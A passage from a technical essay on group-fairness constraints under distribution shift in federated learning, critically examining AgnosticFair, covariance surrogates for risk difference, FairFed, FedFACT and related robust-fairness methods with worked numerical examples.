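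| Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 0 | Covariance | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 3, −1 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 7, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first row, one group 1 patient far below the boundary cancels out three patients just above it. Adding 2 to every score gives the second row, and adding 4 gives the third. These shifts change who gets a place but not the covariance. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the intercept, the constant part of the score, never affects the covariance. The last row contradicts a remark by Zafar and colleagues that equal rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough training set.

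Du and colleagues justify the covariance by citing Wu, Zhang and Wu, whom they credit with proving that it is a form of risk difference. But the same three researchers had already shown in *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2018) that the two can differ substantially. They give one dataset where a linear substitute is 0 and the risk difference is 0.25, and another where the substitute is 0.5 and the risk difference is 0.

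Closer substitutes exist. Zhang, Wu and Wu use curved functions of the distance to derive stricter thresholds that would guarantee a limit on the true risk difference. Lohaus and colleagues found that these constraints often have no solution unless the limit is too loose to be useful. On one small dataset, the limit had to be above about 1.13, although a risk difference can't exceed 1. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the discrepancy to people far from the boundary, whose scores have no upper limit. They recommend a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. In the first row of the table, the groups' averages differ by 0.12 with a standard sigmoid and by 0.47 with one four times as steep, which is much closer to the true 0.50. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026)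 is a more recent study of such substitutes.

The covariance tracks the risk difference less well when the model is flexible. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 Adult records and found that changing τ had no effect on the risk difference unless they also forced the model to be simple. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing a few people's scores by a large amount, which hardly changes the groups' rates. Du and colleagues designed part of their algorithm with neural networks in mind, but their experiments use logistic regression, where the covariance works better.

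The threshold is also hard to interpret. Du and colleagues set τ, the limit on the covariance, to 0.05. They also call a classifier fair if its risk difference is at most 0.05, a figure that Zhang, Wu and Wu attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975, but the two limits are on different scales. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so a covariance of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of about 0.23 in average log-odds. Halving every parameter of the model would halve the covariance without changing any predictions.

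### One round of AgnosticFair

To apply the constraint to other populations, Du and colleagues multiply each person's term by the kernel weight:

C(α, w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā) θ(xᵢ) d(xᵢ)

The full problem is then

min over w of [ max over α of (1/n) Σᵢ θ(xᵢ) lossᵢ(w) ], with |C(α, w)| ≤ τ

As before, the weights must average 1 and each coefficient αₘ must lie between 0 and the cap B. The clients improve w while α stays fixed, and the server then improves α while w stays fixed. With a linear score, one round goes as follows:

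1. The server sends every client the current model w, the coefficients α and a vector φ with one entry per feature. The covariance over all clients is w·φ, so a client can evaluate the global constraint without seeing anyone else's records.
2. Each client calculates the weights of its own nₖ records and looks for the w that minimises (1/nₖ) Σᵢ θ(xᵢ) lossᵢ(w) + c(w·φ − τ)². The second term is a penalty that replaces the constraint, and c sets its strength.
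3. Each client uploads its new model and three sums for every kernel. They add up Kₘ(x) times the loss, Kₘ(x) alone, and (A − Ā) Kₘ(x) d(x) over the client's records. The client also uploads its contribution to φ, the sum of (A − Ā) θ(x) x.
4. The server adds the clients' sums and divides them by n, which gives three totals per kernel, Lₘ, sₘ and Cₘ. It then finds the coefficients that maximise Σ αₘLₘ, subject to Σ αₘsₘ = 1, −τ ≤ Σ αₘCₘ ≤ τ and 0 ≤ αₘ ≤ B.
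5. The server averages the clients' models, giving each client equal weight, and adds up their contributions to φ.

Step 4 is a linear program, since its objective and constraints are linear in α, and standard software solves it quickly. Each client also uploads little data, about 680 numbers per round with 40 features and 200 kernels, as in the Adult experiment.

In Du and colleagues' algorithm, moving weight from one client to another has almost no effect unless the adversary also changes the relative weights within a client. Each client calculates the best w for its own weighted records, and the server then gives every client's model equal weight. Doubling the weights of all of a client's records doesn't change which w is best for them, apart from the effect of the penalty.

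In the one-parameter example, the city hospital's loss is lowest at w = 2 and the rural hospital's at w = 12, so the server's average is 7 in every round, whatever weights the adversary gives the hospitals. The reported losses are also misleading, because each client measures its loss on its own new model. The hospitals would report losses of 0 and 10, while the averaged model has losses of 12.5 and 22.5. Both problems would be smaller if each client took one or a few gradient steps per round instead of finding its optimum.

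The vector φ is also one round out of date, because the clients calculate it with the old α and the server sends it back with the new one. This is easy to fix if the score is linear. Each client could upload once, for every kernel, the sum of (A − Ā) Kₘ(x) x, which is about 8,000 numbers for Adult, and the server could then calculate φ for any α.

### An adversary bound by the same constraint

Du and colleagues argue that the trained model will stay fair on unknown data because the constraint uses the adversary's weights. Their formulas impose a weaker requirement, for several reasons the paper does not discuss.

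The adversary must also obey the fairness constraint. In the linear program, the server can choose only coefficients that keep the current model's covariance within [−τ, τ], so the adversary can propose only populations on which the model already passes the fairness test.

Suppose there are two neighbourhoods with the same mix of groups, the cap allows any mixture of them, and τ is 0.05. The developer has two models:

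| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in neighbourhood 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Covariance in neighbourhood 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss in neighbourhood 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Covariance in neighbourhood 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Worst loss that the adversary can reach | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Model P's loss is highest when the whole population comes from neighbourhood 2. But a population with a share t from neighbourhood 2 has a covariance of 0.30t, so the fairness constraint prevents the adversary from raising t above one sixth, and the worst loss is 0.20 + 0.40/6 ≈ 0.27. P therefore does better than Q in the minimax problem because its unfairness restricts the adversary, even though P is both less accurate and less fair than Q in a town that resembles neighbourhood 2.

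The clients treat α as fixed, so they do not search for models like P. But once training reaches one, the adversary can't choose neighbourhood 2. If a model exceeds the threshold on every population that the adversary could otherwise choose, the linear program has no solution. A constraint that had to hold for every population in the set would rule out P.

### The wrong average and the wrong target

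Group 1's share is usually different in the reweighted population, but AgnosticFair continues to subtract the training average Ā. Suppose that the groups are equally large in training and everyone is at distance 1 from the boundary, so that all patients get a place. If the adversary raises group 1's share to 0.7, the formula gives

0.7 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.2

This is four times the threshold of 0.05, although there is no disparity at all. In general, if p is group 1's share in training and q its share in the target, then

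C(α, w) = true covariance on the target + (q − p) × average distance on the target

The extra term can also hide a real disparity, in addition to producing a false one. Suppose the shares are again 0.5 in training and 0.7 in the target, and the average distance is 0.9 in group 1 and 2.1 in group 0. The formula gives 0.35 × 0.9 − 0.15 × 2.1 = 0, while the true covariance is 0.21 × (0.9 − 2.1) ≈ −0.25.

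The extra term also limits the adversary. If a model has no true covariance and an average score of −2, the adversary can change group 1's share by at most 2.5 percentage points. This limit serves no fairness purpose, since the risk difference doesn't depend on the groups' shares.

Subtracting the target's average would correct the formula, but C would then contain products of the coefficients and step 4 would no longer be a linear program. One solution is to try several fixed values for group 1's share and solve a separate linear program for each value, because the corrected constraint is linear when the share is fixed.

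Weights that ignore group membership may also be unable to represent a shift that affects only one group. In the first section's example, both groups had the same mix of ages in training, and the risk difference rose from zero to 0.20 in a town where only group 1 was older. Weights that depend on age alone change both groups' age mix in the same way, so the risk difference stays at zero whatever weights the adversary chooses. To represent that town, the kernels would also have to depend on group membership.

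The clients' penalty, c(C − τ)², has a different flaw. It is lowest when the covariance equals τ, so it pulls the model towards the threshold instead of keeping it within the limits. With the paper's values of c = 2 and τ = 0.05, the penalties are:

| Covariance | Within the limits? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | Yes | 0.020 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.10 | No | 0.005 |
| 0.15 | No | 0.020 |

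A model with equal average scores for the two groups receives a penalty, and a small advantage for group 1 removes it. The same advantage for group 0 receives the same penalty as an advantage three times as large for group 1. These penalties are small here because τ is small, but a penalty of c × max(0, |C| − τ)² would avoid the problem.

A penalty of this kind does not ensure that the model ends up within the limits. If each increase of 0.01 in the covariance lowers the prediction loss by 0.004, training with c = 2 settles at a covariance of 0.15, because at that point a further increase would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the loss. A developer has to check the finished model's risk difference directly.

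Du and Wu later adapted the approach to data held in one place, replacing the kernel weights with estimates of each record's chance of being included in the training data. Their version has the same weaknesses because it keeps the training average, the penalty centred on the threshold, and the fairness constraint on the adversary.

### What the kernels give away

Sharing the 200 kernel centres with every client is already a privacy risk if they are unaltered training records, because age, education, occupation and marital status together could identify some of the people in them.

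The uploads can also reveal a person's outcome and group. Dividing a client's first sum for a kernel by its second gives the average loss of people near that kernel's centre. If the person at the centre has no close match in the data, this is almost exactly that person's own loss. The server has the features and the model, so it can work out the person's outcome from the loss. Dividing the third sum by the second gives (A − Ā) d(x) for the same person, which reveals their group.

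Such inferences are harder with the wide kernels used in the experiments, which average over many people, than with the narrow kernels a developer might need to protect a small group. Since the server only needs totals over all clients, secure aggregation could hide which client a sum came from, but it would not protect a person who has no close match at any client.

### Tests on census data

Du and colleagues tested AgnosticFair on two datasets, with sex as the group attribute. One was Adult, the 1994 US census data from earlier sections, with 45,222 usable records. The other has 60,420 records from the Dutch census of 2001. *Reranking individuals* (2024) describes the task there as predicting whether a person has a high-level occupation, though Du and colleagues call it high income. They split each dataset so that the training and test populations would differ:

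| Dataset | Client 1 | Client 2 | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% of private-company workers | 20% of other workers | Everyone else |
| Dutch | 80% of people who are married with children | 40% of other people | Everyone else |

The "other workers" in Adult are mainly self-employed people and government employees, going by the category list in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996). All the models were logistic regressions. AgnosticFair used the 200 kernels described in the previous section, and every result is an average over 20 runs.

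The comparison included plain federated learning, the same with an ordinary fairness constraint on the training data, and the agnostic federated learning of Mohri and colleagues. It also included a version of AgnosticFair with kernel weights in the loss but no fairness constraint. These are the results on the test data:

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult risk difference | Dutch accuracy | Dutch risk difference |
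|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | 80.0% | 0.148 | 79.5% | 0.195 |
| With ordinary fairness constraint | 75.3% | 0.085 | 70.1% | 0.096 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 77.7% | 0.115 | 77.4% | 0.124 |
| Kernel weights, no fairness constraint | 82.9% | 0.131 | 81.6% | 0.215 |
| AgnosticFair | 76.3% | 0.020 | 72.1% | 0.037 |

AgnosticFair was the only method with a risk difference below 0.05 on either dataset. It was more accurate than federated learning with an ordinary fairness constraint, by 1 percentage point on Adult and 2 points on Dutch. It was less accurate than plain federated learning, by about 3.7 points on Adult and 7.5 points on Dutch.

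The results do not give separate rates for men and women, so it is unclear whether AgnosticFair closed the gap by predicting high incomes for more women, for fewer men, or both. Whether the change helped anyone depends on which of these happened, as with the levelling-down objection.

Using kernel weights only in the loss gave the highest accuracy on both datasets, but the risk difference on the Dutch dataset rose from 0.195 to 0.215, so making a model more robust to a shift evidently does not make it fairer.

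Du and colleagues also tested a version with kernel weights in the loss and an ordinary, unweighted fairness constraint. Comparing it with AgnosticFair isolates the effect of putting the weights in the constraint as well:

| Adult, test data | Unweighted constraint | Weighted constraint (AgnosticFair) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, private-company workers | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Risk difference, other workers | 0.080 | 0.018 |
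| Risk difference, everyone | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 78.9% | 76.3% |

The weighted constraint helped most with the workers who were scarce in training, as intended. But it also lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and an unweighted constraint with a stricter threshold might have reached a similar risk difference with a similar loss of accuracy. A fair comparison would test both constraints at many thresholds and compare their accuracy at the same risk difference.

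Another test on Adult split the training data evenly among varying numbers of clients. As the number of clients grew, AgnosticFair's accuracy stayed about the same, while a simpler method with a separate fairness constraint for each client became much less accurate.

### Results without a shift

When Du and colleagues split the data at random instead, using 80% for training and dividing it evenly between two clients, they obtained these results on the test data:

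| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult risk difference | Dutch accuracy | Dutch risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | 81.3% | 0.149 | 81.0% | 0.170 |
| With ordinary fairness constraint | 77.2% | 0.024 | 73.5% | 0.033 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 77.9% | 0.148 | 78.9% | 0.155 |
| Kernel weights, no fairness constraint | 81.1% | 0.152 | 80.9% | 0.153 |
| AgnosticFair | 77.5% | 0.030 | 73.2% | 0.027 |

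When the population stayed the same, AgnosticFair and the ordinary fairness constraint performed about equally well, so the extra protection did little or no harm to the results.

The figures for agnostic federated learning are suspicious, however. Both clients have random halves of the same data, so every mixture of them is essentially the same population, and the adversary's choice of weights should barely matter. The method should match plain federated learning, but it is 3.5 points less accurate on Adult. Du and colleagues say that focusing on the worst client lowers overall performance, but that can't explain a gap this large when the clients are alike. Poor tuning seems more likely. If so, the method may also have been at a disadvantage in the test with a shift.

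### Comparison with a constant prediction

A model that gives everyone the same prediction has a risk difference of zero, so it is a useful yardstick for any method that trades accuracy for parity. On the full datasets, its accuracy is the share of the more common outcome. Going by the class ratios in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), this is 75.2% for Adult and 52.4% for Dutch. (The survey and *Reranking individuals* disagree about which outcome is more common in Dutch, but the share is the same either way.)

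Random splits should have nearly the same shares, so on Adult without a shift, AgnosticFair's accuracy of 77.5% is only about 2 points better than predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. A developer could get part of this advantage without any fairness method by using plain federated learning for a randomly chosen 20% of people and the constant prediction for the rest. This would have the same risk difference as AgnosticFair, 0.030, and an accuracy of 76.4%. On Dutch, AgnosticFair is about 21 points better than the constant prediction, so it retains much more useful information than on Adult.

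For the shifted Adult split, the constant prediction's score depends on the share of private-company workers. YData's profile of the main Adult file lists 22,696 of them among the 30,725 people with a known type of employer, or 74%. At that rate, they make up about 92% of the training data and 41% of the test data. Roughly 22% of them earn more than $50,000, compared with about a third of other workers, so the constant prediction would score about 77% on the training data and 71% on the test data.

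AgnosticFair's 76.3% on the test data is therefore better than it first appears, about 5 points above the constant prediction. The training figures are much stranger, because both methods did worse than the constant prediction. Plain federated learning was right for only 75.0% of the training data and AgnosticFair for 74.1%. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, an ordinary logistic regression reached 82% on Adult.

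Equal averaging may be part of the reason, because it gives the second client half the weight even though that client has only about 8% of the training records. Even the plain baseline was therefore trained for a population closer to the test data than to the training data. The models may also have been far from fully trained. The gains over plain federated learning might be different against a stronger baseline.

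The constant prediction's accuracy on the shifted Dutch split can't be calculated without a breakdown of occupation by household type. It would have to be about 20 points higher than on the full dataset to match AgnosticFair's 72.1%.

### How unfamiliar was the test population?

The test data in both experiments contain the same two kinds of people as the training data, in different proportions. The Adult test population, about 41% private-company workers and 59% others, is a mixture of the two clients. Agnostic federated learning already covers such mixtures, and client weights of 0.41 and 0.59 would reproduce this one apart from sampling error. The experiment does not include a shift for which kernel weights have a clear advantage, such as a change in the mix of ages within each client.

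Kernel weights may be unable to reproduce this population. The test data contain 80% of the other workers and the training data 20%, a ratio of 4. For private-company workers the ratio is ¼, so the correct weights for two people who differ only in their type of employer differ by a factor of 16. With a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, their weights can differ by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7, since their features are √2 apart, and adding up many kernels can't raise this limit. If the type of employer isn't among the features, the two people must have equal weights.

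The Adult test population therefore appears to lie outside the uncertainty set. AgnosticFair's risk difference of 0.020 is good evidence that the method can work on a moderately different population, but the constraint did not guarantee that result. A harder test would be to train without the other workers and then measure the risk difference among them.

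## Constraints that must hold for every target in a set

AgnosticFair doesn't guarantee parity throughout its uncertainty set, because its adversary may propose only populations on which the model already passes the fairness test. A stronger demand is that one model satisfies

RD(w, q) ≤ ε for every target q in 𝒬

where RD(w, q) is the risk difference of model w on target q. With ε = 0.05, the two groups' rates of positive prediction would stay within five percentage points of each other on whichever population in the set turned out to be the real one.

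A limit on the loss is easier to extend to new populations than a limit on the risk difference, because a loss limit that holds for every client also holds for every mixture of clients. The risk difference compares two fractions, and changing the mixture changes both their numerators and their denominators (the group sizes).

### Parity at every client but not in the pool

Suppose hospital A has very sick patients, and the model gives follow-up places to 80% of each group. Hospital B's patients are healthier, and the model gives places to 20% of each group.

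| | Group 1 patients | Given a place | Group 0 patients | Given a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Pool | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

The risk difference is zero at each hospital but 0.48 in the pool, because most of group 1 goes to the hospital where places are common and most of group 0 goes to the other one. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

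An adversary that checked only populations drawn entirely from hospital A or entirely from hospital B would find no unfairness. In mixed populations, the risk difference is 0.29 when hospital A supplies 10% of the population, peaks at 0.48 when each hospital supplies half, and falls back to 0.29 when A supplies 90%.

Each group's rate on a mixture is an average of its rates at the clients, so the risk difference on any mixture can't exceed the largest gap between group 1's rate at any client and group 0's rate at any client. In the example, this bound is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. To reduce it to zero, the model would have to give places at the same rate at both hospitals, although A's patients are sicker. If 80% of A's patients and 20% of B's will return, any such model gets at least 30% of the pooled patients wrong, while a perfect predictor would get none wrong.

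### Local and global fairness

Researchers in federated learning usually aim for a weaker goal than parity on every mixture. Local fairness means a small gap between groups at each client, and global fairness means a small gap in the pooled data. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gave an early method for pursuing global fairness through local corrections. Each client can use any method to reduce the gap in its own data, and the server adjusts the weight given to each client's model.

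The server can compute the global gap without seeing any client's rates. Once the clients know the total size of each group, each can calculate its own contribution to the signed gap. Hospital A contributes 72/100 − 8/100 = 0.64 and hospital B contributes 2/100 − 18/100 = −0.16, so the global gap is 0.48. Secure aggregation reveals only this sum. The server then lowers the weight of clients whose local gap is further than average from the global gap, and raises the weight of the rest.

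This rule leaves the weights unchanged in the two-hospital example, because both hospitals have a local gap of zero and are therefore the same distance, 0.48, from the global gap.

Rychener and colleagues prove more generally that no penalty on the difference between the groups' predictions, if it is zero only when there is no difference, can always be written as a weighted sum of the same penalty at each client. The signed gap can be written as such a sum, but a penalty has to treat gaps in both directions as bad, and opposite gaps at two clients may cancel when their data are pooled. Clients therefore need some information from one another. In Rychener and colleagues' method, the server gathers a sample of the model's predictions for each group and sends it out with the model, so that each client can estimate how its own predictions affect the global gap. A hundred predictions per group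 were enough in the main experiments.

They tested this on simulated data that reverse the hospital example. At five of the ten clients, nearly everyone in group 0 has a positive outcome and nearly everyone in group 1 has a negative one. At the other five, the outcomes are reversed. A perfect predictor has a global gap of zero but a gap of almost 1 at every client. Penalising the local gaps made the model much less accurate and did not reliably reduce the global gap, while penalising the global gap kept accuracy high. On records of defendants in Florida, divided into three clients by age, the local penalty greatly reduced accuracy once the global gap fell below 0.1. With the global penalty, results stayed close to those from training on pooled data down to a gap of about 0.05.

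A hospital network may want both global and local fairness, since each hospital answers for its own patients. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on each gap and gives every client its own classifier. Each limit has a weight that rises while the classifiers exceed the limit. The server sets the weight for the global limit, and each client sets the weight for its local one. The weights change how heavily each mistake is penalized. For example, if group 0 is getting too few places, wrongly refusing one of its members is penalized more.

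One version of FedFACT trains classifiers with these costs, blending a shared model with a local one at each client. The other keeps an existing model and only adjusts how its predicted probabilities become decisions. This second version is cheaper, but it has to know a person's group when it makes the prediction. The training version gave these results on Adult, with five clients that differ in how strongly group and outcome are related, and with both limits at 0.01:

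| | Accuracy | Global gap | Largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 85.3% | 0.160 | 0.236 |
| FairFed | 81.9% | 0.107 | 0.128 |
| FedFACT, global limit only | 82.1% | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| FedFACT, local limits only | 81.2% | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| FedFACT, both | 81.2% | 0.006 | 0.024 |

With only a global limit, one client had a gap of almost 0.10. Correcting that lowered accuracy by about one more point. The limits were harder to meet on COMPAS, a smaller dataset about reoffending. With both limits, the training version had a global gap of 0.068 and a largest local gap of 0.079 on the test data, and accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.4%. Zhang, Han and colleagues attribute such overshoots to finite samples.

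FedFACT controls the gap on each client's population and on the pool, but a model can pass all of these tests and still fail on another mixture:

| | Group 1 patients | Group 0 patients | Rate of places, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 10 | 80% |
| Hospital B | 20 | 180 | 50% |
| Hospital C | 90 | 10 | 20% |

Every local gap is zero, and in the pool both groups get places at a rate of 50%. If the model serves a region whose patients resemble an equal mix of A's and B's, group 1's rate there is 77% and group 0's is 53%, a risk difference of 0.24.

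All of these methods also depend on clients reporting their rates correctly. A client that distrusts the server may lie, and one with noisy data may send poor estimates. In *OursFed*, Xin, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a contract that makes truthful reporting the client's best option, and smooth the data statistically to improve each client's estimate. They report a 28.61% improvement in group fairness over the best existing methods, with a trade-off of at most 2.7%. This makes the estimate of the global gap more reliable, but the gap still refers to a single population.

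### The price of a large set

How much accuracy the stronger demand costs depends on what the adversary may change. At one extreme, it costs nothing beyond ordinary parity, because changing only the groups' shares of the population leaves the risk difference as it was. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study this case. If the groups' rates are r₀ and r₁ and group 1's share is π, the overall rate of positive predictions is

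r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

The overall rate of positive predictions is constant in the group proportions π exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. For example, if the rate is 40% for group 1 and 80% for the other group, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as group 1's share of the population rises from 0% to 100%.

Taturyan and colleagues describe changes in group shares as the main driver of bias after deployment. In the two-hospital example, parity instead fails in the pool because the groups come mostly from different hospitals. It would fail by the same amount if the groups' shares changed but each group's split between the hospitals did not.

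At the other extreme, the adversary can give any weight to any person. If at least one person in group 1 gets a place and at least one in group 0 doesn't, the adversary can make the risk difference 1 by putting all of each group's weight on that person. The only deterministic models that avoid this are those that give a place to everyone or to no one.

Randomising doesn't help much. If every patient's chance of a place is between 0 and 5%, the risk difference cannot exceed 0.05. But if a quarter of patients will come back, even a model that perfectly identified them could be right only 76.25% of the time under that limit, compared with 75% for predicting that nobody returns.

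Between these extremes, suppose that no person's weight may be more than ρ times another's. If both groups have a rate r in the training data, the adversary can raise one group's rate to ρr/(ρr + 1 − r) and lower the other's to r/(r + ρ(1 − r)). These are the largest gaps it can create:

| Largest ratio of weights, ρ | Gap when 30% get a place | Gap when 5% get a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
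| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The gap is smaller when few people get a place or almost everyone does, so a strict limit on the gap pushes the model toward treating everyone alike. To keep the gap below 0.05 with a ratio of 4, a model that doesn't randomise would have to give places to fewer than about 1.4% of people or to more than about 98.6%.

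Real shifts can involve large ratios between people's weights. In the Adult test of AgnosticFair, the correct weights for private-company workers and other workers differed by a factor of 16. A set that allows such ratios between any two people contains that test population, but it also contains populations in which accepted men and rejected women become much more common and everyone else becomes rarer. Almost all of the performance lost to robustness comes from guarding against implausible populations like these. A developer who expects the mix of employers to change can exclude most of them by requiring everyone with the same type of employer to have the same weight.

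An adversary can alter people's features instead of their weights. *From Fragile to Certified*, a 2025 paper on Wasserstein audits, defines a classifier as fair if its unfairness stays below a limit for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the data. How hard this limit is to meet depends on how many people are close to the decision boundary, since the adversary can change their predictions by altering their features slightly.

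### A game against every reweighting

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic attempt to train a model under fairness constraints that must hold for every target in a set. On the COMPAS data, a published method for removing bias gave a classifier with a gap of at most 0.02 between racial groups. They then found weights for the same records that raised the gap to at least 0.2, although the distribution of each feature looked almost unchanged.

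In their theory, the adversary may use any non-negative weights that sum to one. The learner looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss among those whose gap is at most ε under every such weighting. Their algorithm solves this as one game inside another.

The outer game is about loss:

1. The adversary starts with equal weights on all records.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss among those that are fair under every weighting.
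3. The adversary shifts weight toward the records that this model gets wrong, and the learner responds again.

The final classifier picks a model at random from all the rounds. After T rounds, its worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most √(2/T) plus the learner's error in step 2. With 200 rounds, √(2/T) is 0.1.

Step 2 is the hard part because it involves infinitely many fairness constraints. Mandal and colleagues first round the weights to a grid, which makes the number of constraints finite (though still exponential in the number of records) and changes any fairness gap only slightly. In the inner game, a second adversary then looks for the weighting under which the current model is most unfair and imposes a penalty there. The learner adds up the penalties so far, which give each person one loss for acceptance and another for rejection, and trains a classifier to minimise the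 total loss. The algorithm stores only the constraints that the adversary picks, so it never has to list all of them.

To find the most unfair weighting, the adversary has to maximise the difference between two fractions. Mandal and colleagues fix each group's total weight, which turns the problem into a linear program, and repeat this for a grid of possible totals. This method is useful when the weights have limits. It isn't needed when they are unlimited, because the adversary can pick one accepted person and one rejected person.

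They prove that the inner game needs a number of rounds proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of records. The resulting classifier has a gap of at most 2ε under every weighting, and the proof shows that its loss is within a multiple of ε of that of the best model that satisfies the constraints. The theorem as printed compares it with the best model of any kind. That can't be right, because a perfect predictor may exist and the previous subsection shows how much fairness under every weighting limits accuracy.

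The experiments also ran far fewer rounds than the theorem assumes. Mandal and colleagues used four datasets of about 2,000 records each: Adult, COMPAS, law students' bar exam results, and crime rates in US communities. For Adult, with about 1,300 training records and ε = 0.05, the constant in the proof gives roughly 19 million rounds. They ran five rounds for demographic parity and ten for equalized odds.

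To test the models, they let each person's weight vary by up to a fraction ε above or below the average, kept the groups' shares fixed, and calculated the largest gap. On most of the datasets, this gap grew more slowly with ε for their classifier than for three established fair methods. Accuracy on the original test data fell by at most 5% to 10%.

This test rewards some undesirable behaviour. If a model accepts fractions r₁ and r₀ of the two groups, its worst gap is

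|r₁ − r₀| + ε [min(r₁, 1 − r₁) + min(r₀, 1 − r₀)]

so two models with the same acceptance rates get the same score, even if one accepts the right people and the other chooses by surname. A model that accepts half of each group has a worst gap of ε, while one that accepts a tenth of each group has a worst gap of 0.2ε. Apart from equalising the rates, a model can improve its score only by accepting nearly everyone, accepting nearly no one, or deciding partly at random, as a classifier that picks among several models does. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with free weights and error rates. The loss of accuracy is therefore unsurprising, and the slower growth is weak evidence that the classifier would stay fair under a realistic shift.

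### When the target's people are known

A developer who knows more about the target population can avoid guarding against implausible targets. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the developer has the features and group membership of a sample of people from the target, but not their outcomes. It also assumes a covariate shift, counting group membership as a feature.

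For demographic parity, that sample is nearly all the developer needs. The risk difference doesn't involve outcomes, so the developer can impose the constraint directly on the people in the sample, without an adversary for the fairness part. With 1,000 people from each group and acceptance rates near 30%, sampling error in the measured gap is about ±0.04. The guarantee covers only this target, so a second town would need its own sample.

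Equal true positive rates are harder because the outcomes are unknown. Rezaei and colleagues use an adversary that chooses each target person's probability of a positive outcome to maximise the loss plus a fairness penalty. Its choices must reproduce certain averages in the training data, such as the average age of patients who came back. They must also agree with an estimate of how many people in each group have positive outcomes, which comes from a first model trained without the fairness penalty. If that estimate is wrong for one group, the penalty will equalise the wrong rates.

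The method they build on makes cautious predictions for unfamiliar people. It multiplies the log-odds by p(x)/q(x), the inverse of the usual importance weight. If a type of patient is ten times as common in the target as in training, log-odds of 2 (a probability of 88%) fall to 0.2 (55%).

They prefer this to importance weighting, which they consider too fragile even for small shifts. Their example uses two normal distributions with the same variance and slightly different means. It is less convincing than it looks, because the average weight over the target is finite, not infinite as they state. For means half a standard deviation apart, the average is about 1.28, although the largest weight is unbounded. The average becomes infinite when the target's variance is at least twice the training variance.

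### When the causes of the shift are known

The method in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2021) needs no data from the target. Instead, the developer must draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and mark the variables that may change between places.

In their example, clinics predict flu from a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature. Some clinics measure temperature properly while others rely on what patients report, and the proportion of children varies between clinics. A model that uses temperature may fail at a new clinic, so the method uses only the other two features. In their simulation, dropping temperature kept accuracy stable under large shifts but made the model less fair. Adding an equalized-odds constraint on the training data fixed this, and the constraint also held at the new clinics.

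The method looks for a set of features S that meets two conditions. First, the outcome must not depend on the place once S is known, so that the model's predictions remain valid. The second condition depends on the fairness measure. Demographic parity requires the distribution of S within each group to be the same everywhere, while equalized odds requires this among people of the same group with the same outcome. The algorithm ranks the possible sets by training error and uses the one with the lowest error that the graph allows.

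If both conditions hold, a model that is fair in training is equally fair on every target the graph permits, however large the shift. Singh and colleagues also prove that, for demographic parity and equal true positive rates, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error over those targets of any fair model.

The conditions exclude many ordinary shifts. For the town full of retirees, age directly affects whether patients come back, so the model must include age to satisfy the first condition. But the age mix within each group is different in that town, so including age breaks the second condition for demographic parity. No set of features satisfies both conditions, so the algorithm returns no model. That is arguably the right result, since the hospitals learn from it that their assumptions can't support a guarantee there.

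A wrong graph is more dangerous than having no solution. The developer can check the condition for demographic parity using the features and group memberships of some target patients, but checking the other conditions also requires target outcomes.

Singh and colleagues tested their method on data from about 24,000 hospital patients, predicting acute kidney injury with sex as the group attribute. They removed half the women from the training data and deleted the results of a key blood test for half the target patients. Their method leaves that test out of the model. Adding the fairness constraint then reduced the violation of equalized odds in the target by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of predictive performance, fell by 0.8%. They knew which feature to exclude because they had created both shifts, whereas hospitals would have to work that out from medical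 knowledge.

### When the training data are a biased selection

Du and Wu consider training records that are a non-random part of the target population, as when a survey reaches educated people more easily. If s = 1 means that a person was selected, the correct weight is

P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, a)

so someone with half the average chance of selection counts twice. Selection may depend on features and group but not on the outcome, and everyone must have some chance of selection.

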